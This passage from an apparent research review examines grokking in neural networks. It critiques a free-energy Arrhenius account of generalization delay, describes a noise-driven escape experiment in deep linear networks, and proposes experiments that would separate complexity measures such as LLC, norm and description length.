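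Kataria found that in grokking, the time to generalize falls roughly as the inverse square of the fraction of data used for training, so doubling the fraction cuts that time to about a quarter. This fits a growing complexity gap between memorizing and generalizing solutions, since a larger dataset increases the complexity of memorizing under several measures. But it would also fit if more data strengthened the gradient towards the rule, so the exponent isn't evidence for any particular measure.

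### Does free energy predict the time to grok?

In December 2025, Lakkapragada tested whether the free energies of the two solutions could predict the delay between memorization and generalization. The idea came from the Arrhenius law of chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the delay is proportional to exp(β·ΔF), where ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two solutions and β depends on settings such as the learning rate.

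Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. For each of these 168, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after generalization, calculated the free-energy difference and plotted it against the logarithm of the delay. The fitted line had a negative slope and a low R², a result Lakkapragada describes as consistent with the hypothesis.

The reported slope could mean that a larger fall in free energy goes with either a shorter or a longer delay, depending on which sign convention the plot follows. The paper defines ΔF as the free energy at memorization minus the free energy at generalization, which is positive if grokking lowers the free energy, but it then states that ΔF is negative. The formula also implies a positive slope when β is positive.

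The sample also leaves out the 332 networks that never grokked, including any whose delay was longer than the run, and this can weaken or distort a relation with the delay. In a second test, on 60 networks of the polygon type, the slope was positive but turned negative under a simpler method of detecting transitions. Lakkapragada calls this test inconclusive.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the Arrhenius law relates the expected crossing time to the height of the barrier between two states. Two solutions can differ by 50 nats whether the barrier between them is low or high. If the ratio of barrier height to noise rises from 5 to 10, the expected crossing time increases by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, even though the two solutions stay the same. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work.

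Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested the barrier version directly in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters and an L2 penalty. With this penalty, a state in which the network has learned only one of two features can be a local minimum, separated by a barrier from the better state in which it has learned both. They started the network in the one-feature state and measured how long it took to escape.

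The noise in gradient descent grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size, so the law predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is linear in the inverse of this ratio. Over a tenfold range of learning rates at a fixed batch size, the linear fit had an R² of 0.991. The barrier inferred from its slope was 0.15, about 50 times the lowest barrier that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated from the loss, so their calculated barrier would not have predicted the escape times. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in parameter space.

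This experiment supports the dependence on noise much more strongly than the first test supports a dependence on free energy. But it varied only the noise, and the deep linear network has no memorizing solution. The delay in this network comes before it learns a second feature, and may or may not resemble the delay in a network that has stored its training set.

Other explanations of the delay also involve the training path and the optimizer. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as an escape from a region where curvature builds up in directions across the main path of training. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) attributes the delay to the time an adaptive optimizer needs to accumulate enough gradient variance to remain stable in the generalizing region. Under either explanation, two networks with the same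 complexity gap could take very different times to generalize.

### Experiments that would separate the measures

A useful experiment needs a setting where two measures predict different winners, or where one measure's prediction changes while the other's stays the same.

The critical dataset size is one such setting. One could also estimate the LLC, MacKay's count and compressed size for the memorizing-only and generalizing-only networks that Varma and colleagues used to measure efficiency. Each measure would then have its own crossing point, and one could compare these with the dataset size at which trained networks actually lose generalization. If the crossings differ by roughly the factor of 20 in the worked pair, the comparison would rule out some of the measures.

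Changing the scale of the parameters separates the norm from measures that ignore scale. Consider a hidden layer that contains both the memorizing neurons, at scale r_m, and the 1,024 generalizing neurons, at scale r_g. If gradient descent trains only the output weights, starting from zero, it converges to the weights with the smallest norm that fit the data. For a pattern that occurs in k training examples, the generalizing neuron then supplies a share of

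k·r_g² / (r_m² + k·r_g²)

of the output. With k = 1, this share is 90% if r_g is three times r_m and 10% if it is a third of r_m. The available functions and their description lengths are the same in both cases, and every perfect fit has the same LLC. The norm alone predicts the change, and it does so without weight decay.

This reduced case only confirms a known property of linear models. Training the hidden layer too would make it a real test, because the scales could adjust. If the initial scales still determined which solution the network learned, the likely cause would be the norm or the speed of learning. Freezing the scales while varying the learning rates of the two groups of neurons could distinguish these causes.

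Another test is to run the sparse recovery task of Notsawo and colleagues with a squared-norm penalty, an ℓ1 penalty and no penalty. This would show whether the penalty or the training process itself determines the winner. Repeating the comparison between weight decay and sharpness-aware minimization at a fixed logit size would remove the difference in prediction confidence between the two methods.

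Training in-context learners at several levels of task diversity, D, would test how complexity grows with D. Growth proportional to D and growth proportional to √D predict very different increases in the switch time, provided the learning rate stays constant and the shrinking loss gap is measured separately.

Experiments on the same networks could separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. If a network normally switches to memorizing its tasks after N* steps of fresh sequences, one could stop adding new sequences at step N*/2 and continue training on those already seen. The network should keep the general method if the switch depends on the number of distinct examples, but switch at about step N* if it depends on the number of steps. Memorizing individual sequences would complicate the comparison, but one could detect it from the loss on new sequences from the old tasks.

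Testing whether complexity determines the final solution also requires starting from both solutions. At each dataset size, one could start some networks at the memorizing solution and others at the generalizing one, then vary the batch size to change the noise. If complexity determines the outcome, both groups should end at the same solution, and the noise should mainly affect how long this takes. If each group stays where it started until the noise is high enough, a barrier is holding it there, and its final solution is not evidence about which of the two is simpler.
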